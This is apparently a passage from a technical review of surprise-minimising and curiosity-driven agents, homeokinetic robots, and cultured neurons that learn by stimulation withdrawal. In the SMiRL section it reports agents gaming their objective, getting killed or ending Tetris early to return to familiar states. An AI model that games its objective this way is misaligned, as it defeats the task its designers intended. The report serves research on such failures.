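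The accounts also differ on learning without consequences. A predictive coding network improves its model whenever its input has structure, whether or not it can act, and the mountain car agent did all of its learning with the engine off. A temporal-difference learner whose values start at zero learns nothing without rewards. To test for learning without consequences, an experimenter can give an agent patterned input it cannot control, then check whether it gets better at predicting or distinguishing the patterns. If it does, simple model-free reinforcement learning cannot be the whole explanation. Model-based reinforcement learning could be, because it learns how the world changes separately from learning about rewards. The result also wouldn't show whether surprise guides the agent's actions, since nothing in the experiment depended on them.

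Whether an agent gives up reward for information distinguishes the two accounts only if the information can't help it get more reward. Da Costa and colleagues cite evidence that people explore deliberately and like to keep their options open, but they also note that exploring generally brings more reward in the long run, so a far-sighted reward maximiser would explore too. Suppose instead that an agent can give up some food to learn which of two equally likely positions a hidden switch is in, and that the switch affects nothing. A reward maximiser should give up nothing. An active-inference agent whose model includes the switch gains ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information from finding out. If it has no preference about what the signal looks like, and its β is 2.89 as in the lever example, it should give up as much as 0.69/2.89, or about a quarter of a unit of food. This amount falls as β rises,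 and reaches zero in the limit where the two theories predict the same choices. A designer could make a reinforcement learner give up the same amounts by adding a bonus for information. With neurons in a dish, the experimenter would first have to find something they will work for, so that they have something to give up.

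## Robots and game agents that minimise surprise

Friston and colleagues trained the mountain car agent to expect a particular place, and that expectation served as its goal. Other researchers have built agents with no goal, only a measure of how predictable their input is, to see whether useful behaviour appears. Ralf Der and colleagues have done this with robots since 1999, under the name homeokinesis. SMiRL (surprise minimising reinforcement learning), a method from 2019, applies the same idea to video games and a simulated humanoid. Inactivity is usually the easiest way to avoid surprise, so both designs need some way to prevent it.

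### Why a predictable robot stands still

In *True autonomy from self-organized adaptivity* (2002), Der and Liebscher describe a robot with a controller, which turns sensor readings into motor commands, and a model, which predicts the next readings. Both learn by reducing the same squared prediction error. The model learns to predict better, and the controller learns to behave in ways the model already predicts well. A robot at rest in a still room has almost constant readings, which even a crude model can predict, so learning can end in this state, the robot's version of the dark room. *Exploration and Exploitation in Visuomotor Prediction of Autonomous Agents* (2013) also warns that the predictor can specialise in what happens when the agent does not move.

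Der and Liebscher first avoided the problem by driving the robot forward at a constant speed and letting it learn only how to steer. They used a Khepera, a miniature wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors. Its controller was a single artificial neuron, and its model predicted that the sensor readings would not change. When a trainer held a table-tennis ball in front of the robot for a while, the robot learned within about 40 steps to keep the ball between its front sensors. It learned this even with one front sensor damaged. After several starts at a shallow angle to a wall, it learned to drive alongside the wall.

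Both behaviours keep the sensor readings steady, so reducing prediction error explains them well. It does not explain why the robot moved at all, because the experimenters had fixed its speed. Der and Martius (2011) conclude in *A General Approach to Self-Organization* that the aim of "keeping things under control" cannot give a robot a drive to explore, since a controller with that aim works to cancel disturbances.

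### Reconstructing the past

In homeokinesis, the robot predicts backwards in time, using its model to reconstruct the previous reading from the present one. The time-loop error is the squared difference between this reconstruction and the actual previous reading, and the controller learns by reducing it.

Der and Liebscher show the effect with a robot that has one sensor, one motor and one adjustable number. Let x be the robot's velocity, c the strength of the connection from sensor to motor, and ξ a small random disturbance:

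x_{t+1} = c x_t + ξ

Suppose the model knows c. It predicts that the next velocity will be c x_t, so its squared error is ξ² whatever the value of c, and the robot has no reason to change c. To reconstruct the past, the model divides the present velocity by c, which gives x_t + ξ/c. Therefore

time-loop error = ξ² / c²

With a disturbance of 0.1, the error falls from 0.04 at c = 0.5 to 0.01 at c = 1 and 0.0025 at c = 2, so the learning rule raises c. While c is below 1, any movement dies away. At c = 0.5, for example, a velocity of 0.1 falls to 0.05 and then 0.025. Once c passes 1, movement grows, and the robot starts to move in a direction that depends on chance. At c = 2, a velocity of 0.1 rises to 0.2 and then 0.4.

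This is because a robot that damps its own motion also removes the evidence of what it was doing. Different past motions lead to almost the same present state, and noise hides the small differences that remain. The past is easier to reconstruct when small differences grow over time.

A real motor has a top speed, so Der and Liebscher passed the command through a function (the hyperbolic tangent) that flattens out near −1 and 1. At c = 1.5, the robot would settle at 86% of top speed in one direction or the other. At that speed, the motor responds only weakly to changes in the sensor, which makes the past harder to reconstruct. With the same disturbance of 0.1, the time-loop error is about 0.004 near rest but 0.064 at 86% of top speed, so the learning rule also discourages constant fast driving. A second adjustable number, a bias on the neuron, drifts against the current direction of travel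 until the robot reverses.

The physical robots, a Khepera and a larger Pioneer, accordingly drove forward for a while, then backward, at irregular intervals. When a robot hit an obstacle, its wheels no longer turned at the commanded speed. Each learning step grows with the square of that mismatch, so the bias changed quickly and the robot reversed almost at once. It did this even though the wheel counters were the only sensors in this control loop. Der and Liebscher report that the robot did not get stuck in corners. Following a ball by camera worked less well on the Pioneer than ball control did on the Khepera, because the Pioneer reacted too slowly for their method of estimating the error's gradient.

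Whether this counts as surprise minimisation is debatable. In the one-number robot, the forward prediction error stays the same as c rises, but the velocity varies more. For c below 1, its variance is 1/(1 − c²) times that of the disturbance, or 1.33 times at c = 0.5 and 5.26 times at c = 0.9. The entropy of the input therefore rises as the time-loop error falls. *Dynamical self-consistency leads to behavioral development and emergent social interactions in robots* (Der and Martius, 2016) describes the time-loop error as balancing high predictability against high sensitivity. *Higher coordination with less control* (2009) reports that a rule for maximising predictive information is equivalent to homeokinesis under certain constraints. Predictive information is the information that past input carries about future input, so it is high when the input is varied but still predictable, and zero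 when the readings are constant. Homeokinetic robots are active because of this added pressure towards variety, which plain surprise minimisation lacks.

### Dogs, snakes and humanoids

Der (2008), in *Artificial Life from the Principle of Homeokinesis*, applied the rule to simulated robots with many joints, which sensed only their own joint angles. Each robot had two small neural networks, a controller and a model of how the joints respond to commands, and both learned as the robot moved.

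A dog-like robot began at rest. Its connections strengthened until its legs moved, at first more or less at random, and after about an hour it was jumping and hopping on its hind legs. When Der hung it in the air, its legs began to swing at a common frequency after 20 to 50 minutes, sometimes in step and sometimes in opposition, as in the gaits of real animals. The motor neurons had no direct connections with one another, so the coordination had to come through the body and the sensors. Der also put the dog on the ground inside three concentric square barriers of increasing height. It soon crossed the first. The second was about half as high as the gap beneath its body, and the dog stayed there much longer, repeatedly moving its legs back and forth over the barrier before getting across. Eventually it reached the third and climbed out.

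A snake robot in a narrow pit coiled around the wall and sometimes jumped almost out of it. A humanoid with 15 movable joints did push-ups and the splits, and two humanoids in a small arena did something like wrestling. Der added a second network to the humanoid that could store movement patterns. After 10 to 20 hours, the robot used fewer poses and held them for longer. Der calls this result preliminary.

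Der says that the dog was not aiming to cross barriers and often turned back. The paper describes the robots' behaviour without measuring it, and does not compare it with that of, for example, a dog whose connections changed at random. Any legged robot that kept moving would presumably also cross a low barrier eventually. The coordinated leg swinging is better evidence, because random commands to separate joints would not keep the legs moving in a steady relation to each other.

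An agent with a goal can also use homeokinesis to explore. Smith Bize (2015), in *Self-Organisation of Internal Models in Autonomous Robots*, combined a homeokinetic controller with actor-critic reinforcement learning and found that the reward improved faster than with classic reinforcement learning.

### Differential extrinsic plasticity

Homeokinesis involves inverting a matrix at each update, which is hard to imagine a synapse doing. *A novel plasticity rule can explain the development of sensorimotor intelligence* (Der and Martius, 2015) proposes a simpler rule, differential extrinsic plasticity (DEP), that a real synapse might implement.

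DEP is a variation on Hebbian learning. An ordinary Hebbian rule changes the connection from a sensor to a motor neuron by the product of their activities. In a robot, this tends to produce fixed postures. A known variation, differential Hebbian learning, multiplies their rates of change instead, but a robot whose commands have stopped changing then stops learning. DEP replaces the actual rate of change of the motor command with one inferred from what the body does next:

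τ × (rate of change of C_ij) = (inferred change in command i) × (change in sensor j) − C_ij

C_ij is the strength of the connection from sensor j to motor i, and τ sets how quickly connections form and fade. An inverse model infers the command that would normally have caused a given change in the sensors. For the humanoid, the model simply paired each joint's sensor with that joint's motor.

Suppose someone pushes the robot while its commands are constant. The reading from one joint changes at a rate of 0.4 and, a moment later, the reading from another changes at 0.5. Under differential Hebbian learning, the product is zero because no command changed. Under DEP, the inverse model maps the second change to a command change of 0.5, so the product is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the connection from the first joint's sensor to the second joint's motor strengthens. The robot then tends to continue the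 movement that the push began. Der and Martius also rescale all the connections to a set overall strength. The robot comes to rest if this strength is too low and moves chaotically if it is too high.

Every simulated robot started with all its connections at zero. The humanoid, now with 18 motors, fell onto its hands and feet, and the impact caused its first sensor changes. It went through many other movements before it crawled forward. With weaker arms, it crawled low to the ground. When it sat on a stool with its hands attached to the cranks of a wheel, it ended up turning the wheel, provided the wheel was heavy enough for its momentum to push back on the arms. Two robots on opposite cranks came to turn the wheel together, although each could sense the other only through the forces on its own joints.

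The rule needed more help with a six-legged robot. Its body is almost the same front to back, and in most runs it swayed or jumped on the spot. Der and Martius then gave it delayed copies of some sensor readings and set its inverse model by hand to favour certain relations between the legs. It developed several walking patterns, including the tripod gait of insects. They also used this robot to compare DEP with differential Hebbian learning. The Hebbian rule could not start from zero, so they copied in the connections that DEP had formed after 10 seconds. A hard shove at 45 seconds changed the behaviour of the DEP robot, but the robot with the Hebbian rule stayed in its existing pattern.

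Der and Martius (2017), in *Self-Organized Behavior Generation for Musculoskeletal Robots*, tried a slightly modified rule on a physical arm driven by artificial muscles and tendons. With a pendulum hanging from it, the arm moved in circles. With a half-filled bottle attached, it shook the bottle lengthwise, and with a brush on a table, it made wiping movements. The controller's only information about these objects was the forces they put on the arm.

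DEP uses no reward and does not minimise surprise. When the body moves in a way that the commands do not account for, the rule feeds that movement back into the connections and amplifies it. A local Hebbian rule that optimises neither objective can therefore produce organised behaviour that looks purposeful. Organised behaviour in a culture of neurons that controls a simulated body could arise in the same way.

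### SMiRL: a reward for familiar states

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, kept the aim of low surprise and changed the environment instead. Their agents live in worlds where doing nothing leads to trouble. The method estimates how probable each state is from the states that the agent has already visited, and rewards the agent for reaching probable ones:

1. At the start of an episode, the agent begins a new record of the states it has visited.
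2. It chooses an action on the basis of the current state, the parameters of a probability distribution fitted to that record, and the number of steps so far.
3. The environment moves to a new state. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the distribution gives to this state, which is its surprisal with the sign reversed.
4. The agent adds the new state to the record and refits the distribution.
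5. After a batch of steps, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of this reward.

In Tetris, for example, the distribution records the fraction of the time that a block has occupied each square of the board. If every square of a 40-square board has been full 10% of the time, an empty square contributes ln 0.9 = −0.11 to the reward and a full one contributes ln 0.1 = −2.30. The total reward is then −4.2 for an empty board and −26.2 for a board with ten full squares. The agent can raise its reward by clearing rows, although it receives no separate reward for doing so.

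The policy needs the distribution's parameters as input because the reward for a state depends on the agent's history. The same board may be unfamiliar at step 5 and familiar by step 300, so an agent that saw only the board would get different rewards for identical inputs. Adding the parameters and the step count makes the reward a fixed function of what the agent sees, as standard reinforcement learning requires. The agent can also learn to accept unfamiliar states early on if they lead to a place that will become familiar.

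SMiRL's surprisal differs from the one that a predictive coding network would lower, because SMiRL's distribution ignores the order of events. Suppose a light strictly alternates between on and off. A model that predicts each moment from the last one soon has a surprisal of zero. SMiRL's distribution captures only that the light is on half of the time, so its surprisal is 0.69 nats at every moment. SMiRL therefore discourages even perfectly predictable change.

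The learning itself is ordinary reinforcement learning. Berseth and colleagues used DQN for the games and TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, for the humanoid. A SMiRL agent in Tetris learns from temporal-difference errors, as any DQN agent does, but these errors compare the familiarity it expected with the familiarity it got. Its success can show that low surprise is a workable objective, but it is no evidence that agents learn by predictive coding. (AXIOM, a game-playing agent from 2025, does roughly the reverse, keeping the game's reward but replacing the neural network with a probabilistic model of objects.)

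### Tetris, Doom and a simulated humanoid

Berseth and colleagues compared SMiRL with an agent trained on the task reward and with two curiosity methods, ICM and RND, which reward an agent for reaching states that it predicts badly. They used a Tetris board 4 squares wide and 10 high, with pieces made of three squares. After 3,000 rounds of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and never lost, matching the agent trained on a penalty for losing. Berseth and colleagues suggest that familiarity may be the better training signal here, because it changes with every move while the penalty comes only at the end. The curiosity agents got worse with training, as they built increasingly varied piles of blocks.

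In two scenarios from VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, enemies throw fireballs at the player. SMiRL agents learned to dodge them and took less damage, while the damage to the curiosity agents grew. The simulated humanoid slid towards the edge of a cliff at 1 metre per second, stood on a treadmill moving backwards at the same speed, or balanced on a pedestal while the program pushed it and threw boxes at it. SMiRL reduced falls in all three cases, averaged over 12 training runs. On the cliff, the humanoid learned to brace itself against the ground. The curiosity agents jumped off the cliff and the pedestal, since falling offers many new positions.

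These environments all become disordered unless the agent intervenes. Berseth and colleagues measured this by estimating the entropy of the states that different agents visited. The figures below give the difference in entropy from an agent that acts at random, for two of their own environments and two Atari games.

| Environment | Curiosity agent (RND) | SMiRL agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 |
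| VizDoom, DefendTheLine | −0.3 | −43.1 |
| Gravitar (Atari) | +30.8 | −26.5 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | +17.2 | −2.9 |

In Tetris and DefendTheLine, random play produces about as much variety as curiosity-driven play, and only skilful play reduces it. In Berzerk, SMiRL has little variety to reduce, and an agent has to act deliberately to see anything new. Berseth and colleagues therefore expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games. In one of them, River Raid, it ended with higher entropy than random play.

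An unstable environment was not enough to make SMiRL agents play well. In VizDoom, they learned to get killed as fast as possible because death returned them to the familiar starting position, so Berseth and colleagues had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, an agent could keep its entropy low by quickly stacking pieces into a tower and ending the game, so they continued the episode on a fresh board after each loss and kept the old states on record. Although SMiRL has no task reward, its designers removed the ways of avoiding surprise that did not look like playing well. They also tested the humanoid in episodes of fixed length, which falls could not end. SMiRL still reduced falls on the cliff and the pedestal, but it had difficulty on the treadmill.

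Designers can also give SMiRL a goal by choosing the states in its initial record. When Berseth and colleagues filled the record with pictures of a checkerboard, the Tetris agent arranged its blocks to resemble one. A humanoid agent was rewarded for walking, and adding eight recordings of walking to its record helped it learn to walk with fewer falls. These agents resemble the mountain car agent, whose designers also chose what it would find familiar. Without such a record, a SMiRL agent's preferences come from whatever it experiences first.

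### Curiosity and the noisy television

Curiosity methods instead train the agent to seek surprise. This helps in a maze with no reward until the exit, because an agent that looks for unfamiliar places will find the exit sooner than one that acts at random. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained both surprise-seeking and surprise-minimising agents in a maze. The surprise seeker learned to reach the goal, while the surprise minimiser stood still.

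Surprise seekers have a weakness of their own, known as the noisy television problem. In a maze that contains a television with a button that switches to one of eight channels at random, each press has a surprisal of ln 8, or 2.08 nats, which learning can never reduce. A new corridor may be more surprising at first, but its surprisal falls towards zero as the agent gets to know it. A surprise-seeking agent therefore ends up in front of the television. Hugessen and colleagues note that researchers have devised various remedies, though the problem often persists.

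One remedy is to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for prediction errors. The agent then soon loses interest in the television, because its predictions of the channel stop improving. Expected free energy also rewards information instead of surprise, but this does not automatically solve the problem. If the agent's model treats the current channel as a hidden cause, the agent gains up to 2.08 nats of information from each look at the screen. It loses interest only if it is rewarded for learning how the television works instead of which channel is on.

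An agent can also combine seeking surprise with avoiding it. SMiRL measures surprise against the current episode, whereas curiosity methods measure it against everything the agent has seen. Berseth and colleagues built a haunted house in which enemies chase the agent and the doors to a safe room change position in every episode. With SMiRL alone, the agent did not explore enough to find the safe room. With a bonus for visiting rarely seen places, it learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise at the start but much less later. A curiosity bonus also improved the humanoid's walking on the treadmill, but it made no difference on the cliff or the pedestal.

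### Choosing between seeking and avoiding surprise

A designer who does not know how unstable an environment is cannot tell in advance whether seeking or avoiding surprise will work. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train an agent to do both. Their method, MOSS, rewards surprise during the first half of each episode and penalises it during the second half. The two rewards would cancel if added together, so the agent keeps two separate sets of skills. A skill is a way of behaving selected by a list of numbers, positive for surprise-seeking skills and negative for surprise-avoiding ones.

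The benchmark used to test MOSS lets simulated robots practise for 2 million steps without a task reward, then gives them 100,000 steps to learn a task with one. It has 12 tasks, divided among a two-legged robot, a four-legged robot and a robotic arm. Averaged over the middle half of the runs, MOSS scored 6% higher than CIC, the surprise-seeking method it builds on, which came second. Most of the gain came from the four-legged robot, which scored 911 with MOSS and 717 with CIC at standing, and 485 and 376 at running. The two methods were about equal on the two-legged robot's running task, at 531 and 535.

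Zhao and colleagues also disturbed the two-legged robot's actions at random on 30% of steps. CIC's performance dropped, but MOSS's hardly changed. In VizDoom, they compared MOSS with a version of CIC that only avoids surprise. MOSS scored 510 against 462 in one scenario and 63,497 against 51,793 in the other. When they gave MOSS a single set of skills for both objectives, it did much worse on the two-legged robot. All these scores were measured after training with a task reward, so they show that varied practice prepares agents well for a task, but they are little evidence of what the agents would do with no reward at all.

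MOSS switches halfway through every episode, whatever the environment is like. Hugessen and colleagues let the agent choose. Before each episode, it decides whether to seek or avoid surprise, using a standard method for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. The payoff is how far the entropy of its states ends up from that of an agent acting at random, in either direction:

payoff = |H(agent) − H(random)| / H(random)

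Suppose random play has an entropy of 20. If avoiding surprise lowers it to 5, avoidance scores 0.75. If seeking surprise raises it only to 22, seeking scores 0.1, and the agent learns to choose avoidance. Within an episode, the agent is rewarded for either increasing or decreasing surprise, but it chooses between the two based on how much it can change the entropy.

The adaptive agent learned to seek surprise in the maze, where it consistently found the goal, while in Tetris it learned to avoid surprise and regularly survived the full 200 steps. Hugessen and colleagues also made a game in which the player catches butterflies that fly at random. Catching them makes the scene more predictable. On a large map, the adaptive agent learned to avoid surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies.

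On a small map, even a random player catches most of the butterflies. Seeking and avoiding surprise changed the entropy by about the same amount there, and the adaptive agent settled on seeking it, which in this game means leaving the butterflies alone. The same happened on the large map crowded with butterflies, and the agent scored low.

Results on simplified Atari games were also mixed. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, and in Breakout, the adaptive agent did about as well as one trained on the real score. In Seaquest and Space Invaders, an agent trained on the real score experienced about the same entropy as a random player, so training an agent to seek or avoid surprise would not have taught it to play well.

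## Cultured neurons that learn when stimulation stops

In SMiRL and homeokinesis, designers wrote an objective into the program that trained the agent. Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom used a much simpler rule to train living neurons, stimulating a culture until it produced a response they had chosen in advance, then stopping. In *Learning in networks of cortical neurons* (2001), they reported that cultures of rat cortex came to produce the chosen response sooner.

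### Training by withdrawal

Each culture held 10,000 to 50,000 neurons. Shahaf and Marom stimulated at one electrode and chose another where the neurons seldom responded, firing 40 to 60 milliseconds after only about one pulse in ten. Stegenga, Le Feber and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Learning on Bursting*, set out the procedure:

1. Deliver single pulses at a steady rate, between 0.3 and 1 per second.
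2. Stop once the chosen electrode has responded to at least two of the last ten pulses, or after ten minutes.
3. Leave the culture alone for five minutes, then start again.

The learning curve plots the number of pulses in each cycle. It fell over the 10 to 12 cycles that Shahaf and Marom published. Their 2002 paper includes a curve averaged over 16 experiments.

Two responses in ten pulses is an easy criterion to meet. If the neurons respond to each pulse independently with a probability of 0.1, they will meet it after 26 pulses on average without learning anything, and about one time in four they will meet it within the first ten. With a probability of 0.2, the average is 11 pulses, so doubling a weak response is enough to cut the average from 26 to 11. Chance alone will also make individual curves uneven. However, according to *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning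 in Cultured Networks* (le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten, 2010), Shahaf and Marom also ran the protocol without the feedback, and the curve did not fall.

A harder task also required that another part of the culture not become more active. *Learning by stimulation avoidance* (Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami, 2017) reports that every culture managed the simple task but only half managed the harder one.

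Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the results. Stegenga and colleagues ran 12 experiments on nine cultures, and the average curve fell by about 0.75 pulses per cycle. Individual curves typically dropped quickly, rose again between the 10th and 20th cycles, and then settled at a low level. In two examples, the response at the chosen electrode returned to its original level during that rise, while the response of the whole network stayed the same.

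Le Feber and colleagues, from the same laboratory, tried the protocol 16 times. They found no suitable electrode in three cultures and ended three other experiments early because the network's response was fading. Of the remaining ten curves, five fell, rose again around cycle 20 and then settled, three were low from the start, and two fluctuated without a trend. Only the first five, out of 16 attempts, look like learning, and their rise came later than the cycles that Shahaf and Marom had published.

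Training changed the cultures. Le Feber and colleagues measured how strongly a spike at each electrode predicted a spike at each other electrode shortly afterwards. They multiplied the fraction of these links that changed by the average size of the change, and got 0.43 after training, 0.20 after a similar period of pulses at random electrodes, and 0.10 after no stimulation. The choice of electrode probably doesn't explain the difference, because fixed and random electrodes produced changes of similar size in shorter experiments. The feedback seems to have made the changes larger, but larger changes are not necessarily the ones the experimenters wanted.

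### The stimulus regulation principle

Marom and Shahaf explained their results with what they called the stimulus regulation principle, which Sinapayen and colleagues trace to the psychologists Clark Hull and Edwin Guthrie. Hull held that animals learn whatever reduces a drive such as hunger. Guthrie held that a reward preserves the animal's last response to a stimulus without strengthening it. In his view, the reward removes the stimulus, so no later action can replace that response.

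The principle, which is closer to Guthrie's view, is that stimulation keeps altering the connections between neurons and removing it leaves them as they are. The culture drifts from one configuration to another until it reaches one that gives the chosen response. The stimulation is then removed, so the drift stops.

Sinapayen and colleagues object that one cycle should then be enough, and that the next round of stimulation should destroy the successful configuration. This objection isn't decisive, because stimulation disturbs a good configuration less than a poor one. By the calculation above, a culture that responds to 20% of pulses receives 11 per cycle instead of 26. Over many cycles, the culture could spend more and more time in good configurations, with occasional relapses.

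Le Feber and colleagues similarly suggest that a culture's activity and connections settle into a balance, and that the training keeps upsetting any balance that lacks the chosen response. They also think the uneven curves point to a more complicated process than strengthening one pathway.

### Learning by stimulation avoidance

Sinapayen and colleagues offer a different mechanism, learning by stimulation avoidance, which needs only spike-timing-dependent plasticity. In their version of the rule, a pair of spikes Δt milliseconds apart strengthens or weakens a connection by 0.1 × 0.95^Δt, depending on which neuron fired first. Suppose that pulses drive an input neuron, and that a spike from an output neuron switches the pulses off:

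1. A pulse makes the input neuron fire, and the output neuron fires 5 milliseconds later. The connection from input to output gains 0.077.
2. Had the pulses continued, the input neuron might have fired again 5 milliseconds after the output neuron. The connection would have lost 0.077, leaving no net change.
3. The output spike has stopped the pulses, so the second input spike never comes and the connection keeps its gain.
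4. When the pulses return, the input neuron is more likely to make the output neuron fire, and the pulses end sooner.

If the output neuron's spike instead triggers the pulses, the input neuron fires just after it and the connection weakens. The network then does less of what triggers stimulation. For neurons with no effect on the pulses, strengthening and weakening tend to cancel out, though not perfectly. In the simulations, connections from a heavily stimulated neuron generally strengthened unless the receiving neuron's firing triggered more stimulation.

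The weak point of this four-step explanation is timing. The simulated pulses came every millisecond, whereas Shahaf and Marom's were at least a second apart. At 1,000 milliseconds, the rule gives a change of practically zero, so the connection keeps its gain whether or not the response ends the stimulation. Sinapayen and colleagues list the pulse rate among the differences between their simulation and the real experiment. In a living culture, some slower process would have to link the response to the end of stimulation.

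### Simulated networks and a simulated robot

Sinapayen and colleagues simulated networks of 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons and stimulated ten of the excitatory ones. The stimulation stopped when at least four of the ten neurons in output zone A, and fewer than four in zone B, fired in the same millisecond. It also stopped after ten seconds without success. Eighteen of the 20 networks learned the task, taking 187 seconds on average, and their reaction time fell to about 0.4 seconds. No networks learned it without stimulation.

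However, both zones became equally active. They fired at different moments, so zone A was often active while zone B was briefly quiet, which was enough to stop the stimulation. To make the zones differ in overall activity, Sinapayen and colleagues suppressed the bursts in which the whole network fires together, and made any spike in zone B trigger 10 milliseconds of stimulation across most of the network. Activity then rose in zone A and fell in zone B. They suggest that bursts may also explain why half of Shahaf and Marom's cultures failed the harder task.

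They then connected a network to a simulated robot in a square arena. The robot moved constantly. Its two distance sensors stimulated the network when it neared a wall, and spikes in two output zones steered it left or right. By the end of training, the robot spent 43% of its time within 80 pixels of a wall, a strip that covers 29% of the arena.

Simulated robots whose networks received constant strong stimulation spent 64% of their time near walls. They received much more stimulation overall than the trained robots, which made them steer at random and so leave walls by accident. When Sinapayen and colleagues matched the average amount to what the trained robots received, the robots spent more than 80% of their time near walls. This is strong evidence that the feedback taught the trained robots to avoid walls, since the amount of stimulation alone did not.

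### Tests in living cultures

In *Neural Autopoiesis*, Masumori, Sinapayen and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on rat cortical cultures of only 47 to 110 cells. Their array had 11,011 electrodes, so they could stimulate and record single neurons. In the first experiment, a virtual robot moved towards a wall, and the culture received pulses when the robot came close. If more than five of ten chosen output neurons fired within a set time after a pulse, the robot turned round and the pulses stopped. They picked output neurons that did not yet respond strongly enough to turn the robot.

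In six experiments with three cultures, the reaction time fell quickly over ten cycles and stayed low. When the pulses stopped at random instead, the reaction time stayed higher and varied more. The second task used a real two-wheeled robot in an arena 60 centimetres square. Pulses became more frequent near the walls, and firing in two groups of output neurons slowed or reversed the wheels. Two of five experiments met the criterion for success, a drop of at least 30% in reaction time.

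In all three failures, and in the experiments where stimulation stopped at random, the pulses came to evoke fewer spikes in the rest of the culture, while the stimulated neurons responded as before. Masumori and colleagues conclude that a culture which cannot stop a stimulus weakens the connections that carry it, in effect ignoring it.

The evidence for this is weaker than the reported statistics suggest. The reported p-values, from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, are 0.012 for six experiments and 0.023 for three. The smallest p-value this test can produce is 0.016 with six pairs of values and 0.125 with three, so either the pairs were not individual experiments or the reported p-values are wrong. Fatigue may also be a more ordinary explanation for the result. Le Feber and colleagues cite evidence that a culture's response usually weakens when pulses come more often than once every three seconds,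 and these came once a second. A culture that learns to stop the pulses receives fewer of them, so its response may weaken less.

Simulated networks reproduced both effects when Masumori and colleagues set the plasticity rule so that weakening was about a third stronger overall than strengthening. Connections from the stimulated neurons grew if the network could stop the pulses and shrank if it could not. When weakening and strengthening were equal, the connections grew in both cases. When weakening was about twice as strong, nearly all connections disappeared and the networks learned nothing. The timing problem also applies here, because they estimated that, for a pair of neurons, the effect needs about 20 pulses a second.

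### A third account

Learning by stimulation avoidance uses neither a reward signal nor a model of the input, and its plasticity rule has no dopamine-like third factor. One can still call the end of stimulation a reward, and a behaviourist would call the training negative reinforcement. *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) classes it as supervised learning, presumably because the experimenters chose the response. But the culture received only pulses or their absence, never a target or an error.

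Sinapayen and colleagues name the lack of prediction in their account as a key difference from the free-energy principle. Masumori and colleagues later suggested that if external stimulation counts as surprise, learning to stop it resembles active inference, though they had not calculated free energy. Whether stimulation counts as surprise depends on what the neurons expect.

Shahaf and Marom delivered pulses at a steady rate through a single electrode. If a culture had a good model of that rhythm, the next pulse would have been unsurprising and sudden silence surprising, so minimising surprise should have given it little reason to learn the response that stopped the pulses. Stimulation avoidance predicts that whatever comes just before the silence will grow stronger, however predictable the pulses were. Surprise minimisation could still explain the learning if the culture was used to silence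 and expected it, because every pulse would then be surprising. With that prior, the two accounts predict the same result, so the experiment can't separate them.

### Regular against irregular pulses

Comparing a fixed pattern of stimulation with an unpredictable one can separate surprise minimisation from reward learning. If both patterns contain the same amount of stimulation, the comparison can also separate surprise minimisation from stimulation avoidance. Suppose a response in one group of neurons triggers 40 pulses over ten seconds, exactly 250 milliseconds apart. A response in another group triggers 40 pulses through the same electrodes, placed at random among the 200 slots of 50 milliseconds in the ten seconds. Once the culture has learned the rhythm, the regular train carries almost no surprisal. The timing of the irregular train carries about 97 nats, which learning cannot reduce.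 A further test would compare regular pulses with silence.

| Account | Regular or irregular pulses | Silence or regular pulses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stimulation avoidance | No preference | Silence |
| Surprise minimisation | Regular | No preference, once the rhythm is familiar |
| Reward learning, if pulses have no value | No preference | No preference |

If the neurons expect silence from the start, surprise minimisation also predicts a preference for silence, so comparing regular with irregular pulses is more useful. None of these culture studies made that comparison, although DishBrain later included a condition in which silence replaced feedback.

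Two trains with the same number of pulses might still differ in their effects. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a pulse that arrives a few milliseconds after a response weakens the connections that produced the response, so the first pulse would have to come after the same delay in both trains. Pulses close together may also have weaker effects, so the experimenter would need to check that both trains evoke the same amount of firing. The experimenter would also need to swap the two groups in half of the cultures, in case one group is more active to begin with.

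Plasticity could also weaken the effect of predictable pulses, as Masumori, Ikegami and Sinapayen (2019) found in simulation in *Predictive Coding as Stimulus Avoidance in Spiking Neural Networks*. They gave one neuron a signal pulse, another a target pulse 10 milliseconds later, and a third neuron pulses at random times. With spike-timing-dependent plasticity on both excitatory and inhibitory connections, the signal came to activate an inhibitory neuron that silenced the target neuron just as its pulse arrived. The target neuron's firing fell, while the neuron with random pulses fired about as much as before. The effect also appeared in random networks of 100 neurons.

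Masumori and colleagues therefore treat prediction as another way of avoiding stimulation. A culture that can predict pulses might favour regular ones only because they make it fire less, which the experimenter could mistake for an aversion to surprise. The simulated networks linked pulses 10 milliseconds apart, within the 20-millisecond range of their plasticity rule, so gaps of 250 milliseconds should prevent this particular effect. But living neurons may have slower ways of adapting to a rhythm, which is another reason to count the spikes each train evokes.

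## Cultured neurons that learn the structure of their input without feedback

Isomura and colleagues stimulated cultured rat neurons on a fixed schedule, to test whether they could learn when their firing had no effect on the stimulation, unlike Shahaf and Marom's neurons, which could end it by firing at the right electrode. They report that the neurons learned to distinguish two hidden causes of the pulses, and that the course of this learning could be predicted by assuming that the neurons minimise free energy. The evidence for the learning is good, but the evidence that free energy explains it is weaker. The method and most of the recordings come from *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation According to the Free-Energy Principle* (Isomura, Kotani and Jimbo, 2015).

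### Two hidden sources

Every second, a program randomly switched each of two hidden sources on or off with equal probability. The culture received the sources indirectly, through two groups of 16 electrodes. In any given second, each electrode in group 1 copied source 1 with a probability of 75% and source 2 with a probability of 25%. In group 2, these probabilities were reversed. An electrode delivered a pulse if the source it copied was on.

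| Source 1 | Source 2 | Average pulses, group 1 | Average pulses, group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On | On | 16 | 16 |
| On | Off | 12 | 4 |
| Off | On | 4 | 12 |
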